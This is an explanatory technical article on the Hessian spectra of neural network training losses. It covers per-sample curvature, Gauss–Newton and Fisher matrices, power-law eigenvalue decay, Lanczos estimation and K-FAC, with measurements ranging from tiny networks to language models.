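# Heavy-Tailed Hessian Spectra in Neural Networks and the Misalignment of Per-Sample Curvature

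## What is the Hessian of a training loss, and what do its eigenvalues mean?

The Hessian of a training loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to a neural network's parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, and so how far an optimizer can move before the local slope no longer predicts well how the loss will change. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are usually large and well separated from the rest, which decrease slowly towards zero. Researchers have proposed several causes for this long tail of small eigenvalues, including that the loss curves in different directions for different training examples.

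A network turns an input into outputs by means of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Collect them in a vector θ with n entries, where n runs from a few hundred in a toy network to many billions in a large language model. The loss L(θ) is a single number that grows with the error of the network's predictions on the training data. The gradient g is the vector of the n first derivatives of L. The Hessian H is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θ_i∂θ_j. For a short step δ, Taylor's theorem gives

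L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Because H is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v satisfies Hv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue, and the full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. For a step of length t along a unit eigenvector v, the second-order term in the loss's Taylor expansion is ½λt².

### A two-parameter example

For example, the loss L(a, b) = ½(5a² + 2m·ab + 5b²) has a Hessian with 5 in both diagonal entries and m in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 5 + m, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 5 − m. The gradient is zero at the origin, so the curvature term gives the entire change in the loss when the parameters move away from that point.

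With m = 4.99 the eigenvalues are 9.99 and 0.01. A step of length 1 from the origin raises the loss by about 5 along the first eigenvector and by 0.005 along the second. Gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η, multiplies the distance from the minimum along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ at every step. At η = 0.1 it removes 99.9% of the distance along the steep direction in one step but needs nearly 700 steps to halve the distance along the shallow one. A larger η speeds up progress along the shallow direction, but above 2/9.99, or about 0.2, each step overshoots the minimum along the steep direction by more than the last.

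The largest eigenvalue λ₁ therefore caps the learning rate η at 2/λ₁, which slows progress along directions where λ is small. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work showing that gradient descent on the full training set typically ends up close to this cap, with η ≈ 2/λ₁.

With m = 6, the eigenvalues become 11 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point rather than a minimum. Changing a or b alone still raises the loss, since both diagonal entries are 5, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount reduces it. Along this direction of negative curvature, gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies the distance from the origin by 1.1 at each step. The diagonal of a Hessian does not reveal such directions, because eigenvectors generally mix many parameters.

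### One matrix per training example

A training loss is normally an average over N examples, L = (1/N) Σ ℓ_p, where ℓ_p is the loss on example p. Differentiation acts on each term of a sum separately, so

H = (1/N) Σ h_p,

where h_p, the per-sample Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ_p. The notation is that of Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*.

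The Hessian H is exactly the average of the per-example Hessians h_p at any parameters, trained or not. The curvature along any direction v, vᵀHv, is therefore the average of vᵀh_p v over the examples. The trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) averages in the same way, but individual eigenvalues generally do not. The largest eigenvalue of H is at most the average of the largest eigenvalues of the h_p, and it equals that average only when all the examples share a leading eigenvector. Misalignment between examples lowers the largest eigenvalue of H without changing the trace, so the other eigenvalues must have a larger sum.

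Published Hessian eigenvalues depend on how the loss is scaled and which parameters are included. Some software sums the example losses instead of averaging them, and some also divides by the number of outputs, as Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) point out in their tutorial, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. With 50,000 examples, summing makes every eigenvalue 50,000 times larger than averaging does but leaves their ratios unchanged. Many studies also restrict the Hessian to the parameters of one layer, which gives a square block on the diagonal of the full matrix.

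### The Gauss–Newton term and the residual term

Each per-sample Hessian splits into two parts. The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs, so write ℓ_p = c(f(θ), y), where f is the vector of C outputs on example p, y is the correct answer and c is a function, such as squared error, that scores one against the other. The chain rule gives the first derivative:

∂ℓ_p/∂θ_i = Σ_k (∂c/∂f_k)(∂f_k/∂θ_i).

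Both factors in each product depend on θ. Differentiating again with the product rule yields one term from each factor:

h_p = JᵀAJ + Σ_k (∂c/∂f_k) ∇²f_k.

Here J is the C × n matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, A is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of c with respect to the outputs, and ∇²f_k is the matrix of second derivatives of output k. The first part, JᵀAJ, is the Gauss–Newton term, and the second is the residual term. The weights ∂c/∂f_k in the residual term measure the remaining error. For squared error with the usual factor of ½, each weight is the output minus its target.

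If c is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, then vᵀJᵀAJv is never negative, so any negative eigenvalue of H must come from the residual term. Dangel and colleagues work through a standard test function for optimizers, (1 − x)² + α(y − x²)², which is a sum of squares of two "outputs". With α = 10, at the point x = 0, y = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues −38 and 20, whereas the Gauss–Newton term has 2 and 20. The residual term adds −40 to the first eigenvalue. The two matrices agree on the curve y = x², because the error in the second output is zero there and the first output is linear.

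Neural network Hessians can also have negative eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed exact Hessians of small classifiers and still found negative eigenvalues, small in magnitude, after training. Meterez and colleagues found them in a language model with 150 million parameters outside its embedding layers. When they approximated its training with a quadratic, they kept only the Gauss–Newton term, because a quadratic with negative curvature has no lower bound and an optimizer can keep decreasing it indefinitely.

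The residual term can also vanish because of the network's architecture. In a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the outputs are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are held fixed. The second derivatives ∇²f_k within that layer are therefore zero wherever they exist, so the layer's block of the Hessian equals its Gauss–Newton term. Smooth activation functions do not have this property.

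### Classification with softmax

Classifiers and language models usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, π_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j). The cross-entropy loss is then −log π_y, where y is the correct class. Its first derivatives with respect to the outputs form the vector π − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in place y and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating once more gives

A = diag(π) − ππᵀ,

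a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal minus the product of π with itself. The correct label does not appear in it.

For one example, the Gauss–Newton term JᵀAJ passes through only C outputs, so its rank, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is at most C. Softmax lowers this bound to C − 1, because adding the same constant to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, which makes A times the all-ones vector zero. In a ten-class problem, the term therefore has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, even if the network has millions of parameters. For one next-word prediction by the language model of Meterez and colleagues, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the bound is 8,191. Averaging over N examples raises the bound to N(C − 1), which is reached only if the examples contribute independent directions. These bounds don't apply to the residual term.

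Curvature also depends on how confident the prediction is. With two classes, the one nonzero eigenvalue of A is 2π₁π₂. It equals 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99. Confident predictions therefore contribute little curvature unless J is large. With squared error, by contrast, A is the identity matrix whatever the network predicts.

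### Fisher information

Many papers replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sensitive the network's predicted distribution is to changes in its parameters. To compute F, one draws a label for each input from the network's own predicted probabilities, multiplies the gradient of that label's log-probability by its own transpose, and averages over labels and inputs.

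For softmax outputs, the result is the Gauss–Newton term. When labels are drawn from π, the vector π − e_y has mean zero and covariance diag(π) − ππᵀ, which is A, and multiplying by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right gives JᵀAJ. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the usual condition for the equality to hold more generally, which is that the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) includes a proof. In such a family, the log-probability is linear in the outputs apart from a normalizing term that does not depend on the label, so its second derivative with respect to the outputs is the same for every label. Squared error also meets the condition because it corresponds to a Gaussian with fixed variance.

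For these losses, F differs from H by exactly the averaged residual term. The difference would disappear if the labels followed the network's probabilities, because the weights π − e_y would then average to zero on each input. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) therefore describes F as approaching H when the model's distribution approaches the true one. Zhang and colleagues object that training does not reach this limit. Each training input has one fixed label, so the network would have to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which softmax only approaches as the network's weights grow without bound.

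Their argument rules out exact equality at finite weights but does not establish the size of the gap. For cross-entropy, good training accuracy alone does not show that the gap is small relative to the Gauss–Newton term, because both terms shrink together. In the two-class case with a probability of 0.99 on the correct label, for example, each residual weight has size 0.01 and the eigenvalue of A is about 0.02. For squared error, A stays fixed as the residual weights shrink, so the Gauss–Newton approximation is safer.

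A third matrix, the empirical Fisher, uses the training labels instead of labels sampled from the network's predictions. It takes less computation, but Dangel and colleagues warn that it equals neither the Fisher matrix nor the Gauss–Newton term.

### Outliers, bulk and heavy tails

Sagun and colleagues described the spectrum as a "bulk" of eigenvalues concentrated around zero and "edges" scattered away from zero. Later authors mostly call the edges outliers. Outliers are the few large eigenvalues clearly separated from the rest, and the bulk is everything else.

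A spectrum is heavy-tailed when its eigenvalues fall off slowly over several orders of magnitude and the bulk has no sharp upper edge. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian noise instead concentrate in a fixed interval and stop abruptly at its ends. In probability theory, the term most often covers any density that decays more slowly than an exponential (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025, *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*). One example is a power law, in which the density is proportional to a fixed negative power of the value. Others, including log-normal densities and power laws with an exponential cutoff, can look the same in finite data. A straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes is therefore good evidence of a heavy tail but weaker evidence of a power law.

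The word "tail" can be confusing because it is used for both ends of the spectrum. The heavy tail of an eigenvalue density lies at the large values, but authors who plot eigenvalues against rank, such as Meterez and colleagues, often use "tail" for the small eigenvalues at the far right.

### Two exponents for one power law

Some authors sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fit λ_i ∝ i^(−s), where i is the rank and s the rank exponent. Others fit the density of eigenvalues, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−β). The two describe the same law, and counting converts one into the other. The rank of an eigenvalue is the number of eigenvalues at least as large as it. Solving λ = λ₁i^(−s) for i gives that number as (λ/λ₁)^(−1/s). The density is the rate at which the count grows as λ falls, so differentiating gives

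ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−(1 + 1/s)), or β = 1 + 1/s.

*Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) derives the conversion using this cumulative count, and *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives it by counting the points in a thin slice of ranks.

For s = 1 the density exponent is 2. If λ₁ = 100, the eigenvalues are 100, 50, 33.3 and so on. About 90 of them lie between 1 and 10, and about 900 between 0.1 and 1. With each tenfold drop in size, ten times as many eigenvalues lie in an interval a tenth as wide, so the density rises a hundredfold.

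*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports both exponents for LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Meterez and colleagues give only rank exponents.

| Matrix | Source | Rank exponent s | Density exponent 1 + 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian, LeNet on MNIST | Xie and colleagues | 1.009 | 1.991 |
| Gauss–Newton, language model | Meterez and colleagues | 0.96 | 2.04 |
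| Hessian, language model | Meterez and colleagues | 0.65 | 2.54 |

When eigenvalues fall more steeply with rank, the rank exponent is larger, the density exponent is smaller, and the tail is heavier. Xie and colleagues write β for the density exponent, but Meterez and colleagues use β for an unrelated quantity. The two values near 1 also come from different parts of the spectrum. Xie and colleagues tested roughly the thousand largest eigenvalues, whereas Meterez and colleagues fitted the far end of the ranking, comparing spectra at ranks between a hundred thousand and ten million.

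An exponent near 1 also means that the small eigenvalues together make up a large share of the trace. If λ_i = λ₁/i held for all 168 million parameters of a network, the ten largest eigenvalues would account for only about 15% of the trace.

### Other heavy tails in deep learning

Researchers also use the term "heavy-tailed spectrum" for weight matrices. A layer's weight matrix W contains its parameters, and the spectrum in question is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, which can be computed without the loss or its derivatives. Hodgkinson and colleagues cite evidence that these eigenvalues are heavy-tailed in well-trained networks even though the individual weights are not. They propose a common family of random-matrix models for this and for heavy-tailed Hessians, but finding heavy tails in one spectrum does not establish that the other has them.

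The second concerns gradient noise. Most training computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the noise is the difference between that gradient and the full-dataset gradient. The noise is heavy-tailed when unusually large differences occur often. Researchers describe this with a tail index, which is 2 for Gaussian noise and lower for heavier tails. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports indices between about 1.12 and 1.25 for a small image classifier. In a 287-million-parameter language model, the index was near 2 for the attention matrices but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for one of the two matrices in each feed-forward block. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also reports heavy-tailed noise in a small language model.

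Gradient noise is linked to curvature. Zhang and colleagues derive, for fully connected layers late in training, a noise covariance proportional to the average of h_p². But a covariance matrix describes how large the noise typically is in each direction, while a tail index describes how often extreme values occur, so even Gaussian noise can have a covariance matrix with a power-law spectrum.

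## How are the eigenvalues of such a large matrix measured?

The Hessian of a network with n parameters has n² entries. For the 168-million-parameter language model of Meterez and colleagues, that is about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take more than 100 petabytes to store at four bytes each. Symmetry only halves the storage, and a full eigendecomposition would take on the order of n³ operations. Researchers therefore compute exact spectra only for very small networks. For larger ones, they multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors and infer the spectrum from the results.

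### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. To compute it, a program takes the gradient g, forms the single number g·v, and differentiates that number again while holding v fixed:

Hv = ∇(g·v).

For the two-parameter loss of the previous section, the gradient g is (5a + mb, ma + 5b). With v = (1, 0), g·v is 5a + mb, and its gradient is (5, m), which is Hv, the first column of H. In a network, backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, does both differentiations. The memory needed grows with n rather than n². *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) reports about six seconds per Hessian-vector product on an Apple processor, for an image classifier with 23.6 million parameters and a batch of 128 images.

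Software that splits very large models across many GPUs often discards information that the second differentiation needs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compute two ordinary gradients at slightly shifted parameters:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

If ε is too large, the loss is no longer close to quadratic over the step, and if it is too small, the two gradients are so close that rounding errors dominate their difference. Granziol and Juarev estimate that, with the best ε for each precision, the typical error is about 10⁻⁵ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers. On a 160-million-parameter language model, they saw clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of ε can hide the outliers completely.

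### Lanczos quadrature

Lanczos quadrature turns a series of such products into an estimate of the whole spectrum. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, adapted it to networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
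2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁·Hq₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁, record the length β₁ of what remains, and divide by β₁ to get a new unit vector q₂.
3. Multiply q₂ by H, subtract the components along q₁ and q₂, and rescale to get q₃. Continue until there have been m products. The number m is the depth of the probe.
4. Build an m × m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal, the β's directly above and below, and zeros elsewhere.
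5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T, which is easy because T is small.

T has only three diagonals because H is symmetric. In exact arithmetic, Hq_k overlaps only with q_k and its two neighbours:

Hq_k = β_{k−1}q_{k−1} + α_k q_k + β_k q_{k+1}.

The eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, estimate the eigenvalues of H. Each Ritz value has a weight equal to the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights sum to 1.

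Each weight indicates how many eigenvalues its Ritz value represents. If u_i is the i-th eigenvector of H, the squared components (q₁·u_i)² of the start vector also sum to 1, and for a random start each averages 1/n. The Ritz values and weights approximate the distribution that puts weight (q₁·u_i)² at each λ_i, and they match its first 2m − 1 moments (the weighted averages of λ, λ² and so on). Multiplying a weight by n therefore gives an approximate count.

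For example, take a 3 × 3 matrix with eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and a start vector with equal components along all three eigenvectors. Two Lanczos steps give Ritz values of 9.95 and 0.45, with weights 0.34 and 0.66. Multiplying the weights by 3 gives estimated eigenvalue counts of about 1 and 2. The first Ritz value is close to the eigenvalue 10, while the second replaces the eigenvalues 1 and 0 with a single value near their average.

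### Depth and resolution

The extreme eigenvalues converge first, so a shallow probe is enough to find the outliers. Vigna and Bontemps use a depth of 10 to find the nine leading eigenvalues of their classifier. For the bulk, which takes far more computation, Meterez and colleagues ran probes of depth 1,200 and averaged every product over 10 million tokens.

At that depth, rounding errors gradually make the vectors q_k stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm finds the same large eigenvalues again, producing duplicates called ghosts. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found several within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recommends staying below 20 steps unless the program corrects for them. The remedy is full reorthogonalization, which stores every earlier vector and subtracts its component from each new one. Meterez and colleagues did this twice per step. Their 1,200 vectors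 of 168 million four-byte numbers filled about 750 GiB, spread over 16 H100 GPUs. Without the correction, accuracy broke down at a depth of around 100, whatever the numerical precision.

The measurements used only one random start vector for each matrix. Deep in the bulk, each Ritz value represents a large block of eigenvalues, so its weight already averages over many random components. On synthetic spectra with known eigenvalues, the estimates stayed close to the true values far into the tail.

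As a rule of thumb, a probe of depth m can resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m². The limit depends on m² because m matrix-vector products give the algorithm polynomials in H of degree up to m, and these can change sharply over a distance of about λ₁/m² near the end of the interval from 0 to λ₁. At depth 10 the limit is λ₁/100, and at depth 1,200 it is λ₁/1,440,000. If the eigenvalues followed λ_i = λ₁/i exactly, the first probe would reach rank 100 and the second would reach about rank 1.4 million.

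The rule suits the Gauss–Newton term, whose smallest eigenvalues lie at one end of the range. The Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, so its small ones lie in the middle, and Lanczos has to resolve both ends first. Meterez and colleagues estimate that this halves the effective depth, which would raise the smallest resolvable eigenvalue to λ₁/360,000. Resolution would be much worse for a spectrum with equally many large eigenvalues on both sides, because a polynomial of degree m resolves only about λ₁/m in the middle of an interval. Their rank exponent of 0.65 for the Hessian therefore comes from a less well-resolved tail than the 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton term.

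Granziol's measurement of a 70-billion-parameter model shows how little a run with few steps reveals about the bulk. Ten steps on news text gave ten Ritz values. Nine had magnitudes between about 1,900 and 72,000, and their combined weight corresponds to some 26 eigenvalues. The tenth, 0.000001, represented all the other eigenvalues. On Wikipedia text, the corresponding value was 0.0145. Granziol points out that such a result cannot show whether the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero or merely small. It also gives no information about how they decay.

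### Small samples

Lanczos quadrature estimates the spectrum of whichever Hessian is used in the Hessian-vector products, often that of a small batch. Vigna and Bontemps repeated their measurement with growing sets of images, each containing the previous one. They also compared the space spanned by the nine leading eigenvectors with the one they found from 512 images.

| Images | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₉ | Mean angle to the 512-image space |
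|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 897.5 | 431.8 | 55.0 | 34.7° |
| 128 | 639.9 | 357.3 | 55.8 | 24.2° |
| 256 | 462.6 | 324.8 | 54.0 | 14.3° |
| 512 | 522.0 | 296.0 | 42.9 | – |

The angles probably underestimate the error, because the 512 images include all the smaller sets and are only about 1% of the training data.

Small batches also overestimate λ₁ on average, because misalignment between examples lowers the largest eigenvalue as the sample grows. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) shows this effect for another image classifier, where a batch of 128 raised the outlier eigenvalues and widened the bulk. A small batch limits the rank of the Gauss–Newton term too. In a ten-class problem, 128 images give it at most 128 × 9 = 1,152 nonzero eigenvalues.

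Language-model measurements seem less sensitive to the amount of data, perhaps because every token is a separate prediction. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between using 10 million and 100 million tokens, although they compared the two only for the Gauss–Newton term rescaled by the Adam optimizer. Granziol and Juarev increased the data 30-fold for their 160-million-parameter model and saw little change.

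In exact arithmetic, Ritz values lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, so a negative Ritz value means that the sampled Hessian has negative curvature, though the full Hessian may have none. Vigna and Bontemps attribute a value of −1.1 in one of their runs to the small batch. For a 12-billion-parameter model, Granziol found that negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used more of the text the model had been trained on. On other text, they shrank but remained large. Negative curvature measured on data the model was not trained on is therefore weak evidence about the curvature of the training loss.

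### Fitting a power law

Even when a spectrum is measured accurately, its functional form may remain uncertain. Xie and colleagues fitted power laws by maximum likelihood and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. They describe a spectrum as a power law when the test does not reject that fit. The test rules out some poor fits, but other distributions may also pass it.

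A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the eigenvalue is Gaussian, is the most common alternative. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, with slope

−1 − (ln λ − μ)/σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln λ. With σ = 4, the slope changes by only 0.14 for each tenfold change in λ. Over two orders of magnitude it might run from −1.86 to −2.14, which is hard to tell from a power law with density exponent 2. Over six orders it would run from −1.57 to −2.43, and the curvature would be visible.

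Comparing the likelihoods of several distributions is therefore more informative than testing one. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) made this comparison for covariance matrices of brain activity in 16 regions. A power law fitted better than an exponential in 14 regions, but a log-normal fitted as well as the power law in all 16. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) pooled the weight-matrix eigenvalues of 100 small networks and found that log-normals, truncated power laws or stretched exponentials fitted better than pure power laws. Neither result concerns Hessians, but the same ambiguity applies to them. These tests also assume that eigenvalues are independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent.

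### The whole matrix, one block and K-FAC

Papers use the word "Hessian" for at least three different objects.

| Object | How researchers obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Hessian | Products over all parameters | Nothing, apart from sampling and depth errors |
| One layer's block | Products with v set to zero outside the layer, keeping only that layer's entries | Curvature between layers |
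| K-FAC | Two averaged matrices per layer | Curvature between layers, the residual term, and the pairing of activations with gradients |

A block's largest eigenvalue can't exceed that of the whole matrix, and the traces of all the blocks add up to the trace of the whole. Beyond that, we can infer little about the full spectrum from a block's spectrum.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates a block without any Hessian-vector products. Let a be the layer's input on one example and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. The layer's weight gradient combines every entry of a with every entry of s. If the labels come from the model's own predictions, the layer's Gauss–Newton block for softmax outputs is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the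 whole of the other. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

average(aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ average(aaᵀ) ⊗ average(ssᵀ).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, Kronecker factorization replaces a block of 10¹² entries with two matrices of a million entries each. Each of the block's million eigenvalues becomes the product of one of the first matrix's 1,000 eigenvalues and one of the second's 1,000.

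K-FAC's approximation is exact if aaᵀ and ssᵀ are uncorrelated across examples. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a² and s² are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true average of a²s² is 2, but K-FAC gives 1 × 1 = 1. If a² is instead 2 when s² is 0, and 0 when s² is 2, the true average is 0, but K-FAC still gives 1. K-FAC therefore discards information about individual examples that is needed to measure misalignment.

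*Under the Influence* (2026) describes a variant called EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but uses one more pass over the data to re-estimate the curvature along each of them. In *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the approximations on small networks trained on 8 × 8 images of digits, and found that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues caused most of the error. This is a reason not to treat a K-FAC spectrum as a measured Hessian spectrum, although K-FAC is still useful for models so large that the alternatives take a lot of compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion parameters, and other researchers have used K-FAC to study memorization.

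### Is the Hessian nearly block-diagonal?

Using separate blocks is safe only if the entries outside them matter little. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* that some of these entries become relatively small as the number of classes C grows. Their blocks are smaller than a layer, and each contains the weights of one neuron or one output class.

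The reason is simplest for a linear classifier with softmax. At random initialization, the predicted probability π_i of each of the C classes is about 1/C. The curvature within one class's weights is proportional to π_i(1 − π_i), or about 1/C, and the curvature between two classes is proportional to π_iπ_j, or about 1/C². The ratio of between-class to within-class curvature is therefore about 1/(C − 1). In a network with one hidden layer, the ratio for the hidden layer falls more slowly, as 1/√C. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and random weights. Dong and colleagues studied curvature between layers mainly by experiment, and found that with cross-entropy loss its initial striped pattern faded during training.

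Small entries outside the diagonal blocks can together have a large effect. For example, adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the outputs equally, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. Using only the diagonal blocks would give that direction about as much curvature as others.

Granziol and Juarev tested much larger blocks, each a whole transformer layer, in trained language models. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then by the same vector with everything outside one layer set to zero, and compared the results within that layer. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. The other 27 layers together therefore contributed much more to the full result than the layer itself.

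Granziol and Juarev report an error of 1.21 and a cosine similarity near zero for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model. This result is less convincing. With exact products and a random vector, the contributions from different layers are uncorrelated on average, so the error should not normally exceed 1. The measured discrepancy was only about 0.004 in absolute size, smaller than the error of 10⁻² they estimate for 16-bit products, and their description of the experiment does not rule out mixed precision.

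The theorem and the measurements are compatible because the theorem concerns neurons and classes within a layer before training, while the measurements concern whole layers after training. Hong and colleagues point out that the residual term vanishes only within layers in ReLU networks, so it may also account for part of the coupling.

Layer blocks can still work well for training. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 150 million parameters with updates based on the Gauss–Newton term. With very large batches, the full version reached a target loss in 54 steps and the layer-by-layer version in 78, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong optimizer. Training only requires steps that lower the loss, and Abreu and colleagues adjusted the length of each step by checking the loss directly. But an estimate of the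 full spectrum from separate layers is accurate only if the neglected curvature between layers is small.

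## What do measured spectra look like, from small networks to language models?

Between 2016 and 2026, researchers measured Hessian spectra in networks with as few as 18 parameters and as many as about 120 billion. Most trained networks had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Researchers know much less about how the small ones decay. In histograms from early studies, the small eigenvalues merged into a single peak at zero, and studies of the largest models have used only about ten Lanczos steps. The most detailed evidence about the small eigenvalues therefore comes from a modest-sized language model.

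### Exact spectra of tiny networks

Sagun and colleagues trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer on 1,000 MNIST digits and computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian. A network with two hidden units has 1,600 parameters, and one with ten has 7,960. After training, most eigenvalues were at or near zero, and adding hidden units mainly increased their number.

The effect of size was clearer on a simpler problem, telling apart two clusters of points in the plane. Their networks had 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters. The spectrum had two isolated large eigenvalues, and enlarging the network only made the peak at zero taller. Squared error gave the same pattern as cross-entropy. Widening the clusters until they overlapped increased the two large eigenvalues by much more than their variation over 5,000 random initializations. The weights stayed about the same size, so larger weights alone could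 not account for the growth.

From these results, Sagun and colleagues concluded that the large eigenvalues depend on the data and the bulk depends on the architecture. Another of their experiments fits this division less well. When they replaced the digits with random patterns but kept the architecture, the whole spectrum changed, both before and after training. Blank pixels may be part of the reason. Pixels at the edge of MNIST images are blank in almost every digit, and a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank cannot affect the loss. Each such weight adds a zero eigenvalue. Random patterns have no blank pixels, so some of the peak at zero probably comes from the data.

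### Image classifiers with millions of parameters

Ghorbani and colleagues used Lanczos probes of depth 90 on much larger image classifiers. They first checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, whose exact spectrum they could also compute. The area between the estimated and exact densities was about 0.0012, where the total area under each is 1. They then measured ResNet and VGG networks, two standard families of image classifier, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All but one of these networks had at least 10 million parameters. Each Hessian covered the entire training set, so the results do not have the small-batch errors described in the previous section.

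At initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. They disappeared within the first 1% of training steps, and the overall shape then changed little.

The outliers depended strongly on batch normalization, which rescales a layer's intermediate values using their mean and variance over the current batch. Large isolated eigenvalues appeared quickly in networks without it and were almost absent in networks with it. The data was the same in both cases, so architecture affects the outliers too.

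Ghorbani and colleagues then changed only how the normalization layers calculated their statistics. Outliers reappeared and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue barely changed. Training speed therefore depends on how far the largest eigenvalue stands above the others, as well as on its size.

These measurements give little information about the shape of the bulk near zero. To draw a smooth density, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each eigenvalue with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.000001 therefore fall in the same peak, and the plots cannot show whether the values between them follow a power law.

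### Power laws

Xie and colleagues looked instead at how the eigenvalues fall with rank. For LeNet, they fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.009, which makes the thousandth eigenvalue about a thousandth of the first.

A power law can look like a bulk with outliers when the axis is linear. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is exactly 100/i. The first four are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, while the hundred at ranks 901 to 1,000 all lie between 0.100 and 0.111. A histogram would show a few separate bars and a tall peak, even though the sequence has no break. Evidence for a distinct group of outliers requires a larger gap, or a sharper change of slope, than a single power law would produce.

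*Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) also reports power-law behaviour in models small enough for a full eigendecomposition. The paper studies training with noise added to protect the privacy of the training data, and it uses a curve fitted to the spectrum only to put an upper limit on eigenvalues that would take too long to compute. The curve describes the logarithm of each eigenvalue as a power of the logarithm of its rank, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes only if that power is 1. The fit is therefore better evidence for slow decay than for an exact power law.

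In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended the power-law claim from convolutional image classifiers to language models. They report power laws for well-trained networks and, like Xie and colleagues, explain them with a maximum-entropy argument. The restriction to well-trained networks matters because a power law in positive eigenvalues does not fit the large negative eigenvalues that Ghorbani and colleagues found at initialization. Five of the seven authors also wrote the paper by Xie and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. According to Granziol and Juarev, the work covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

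Tang and colleagues also link the power law to generalization, which is how well a model performs on data outside its training set. Researchers often try to predict generalization from measures of sharpness, such as the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. Tang and colleagues report that these measures often work well for convolutional networks but are nearly useless for language models. They found that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian, however, "can effectively predict generalization during training".

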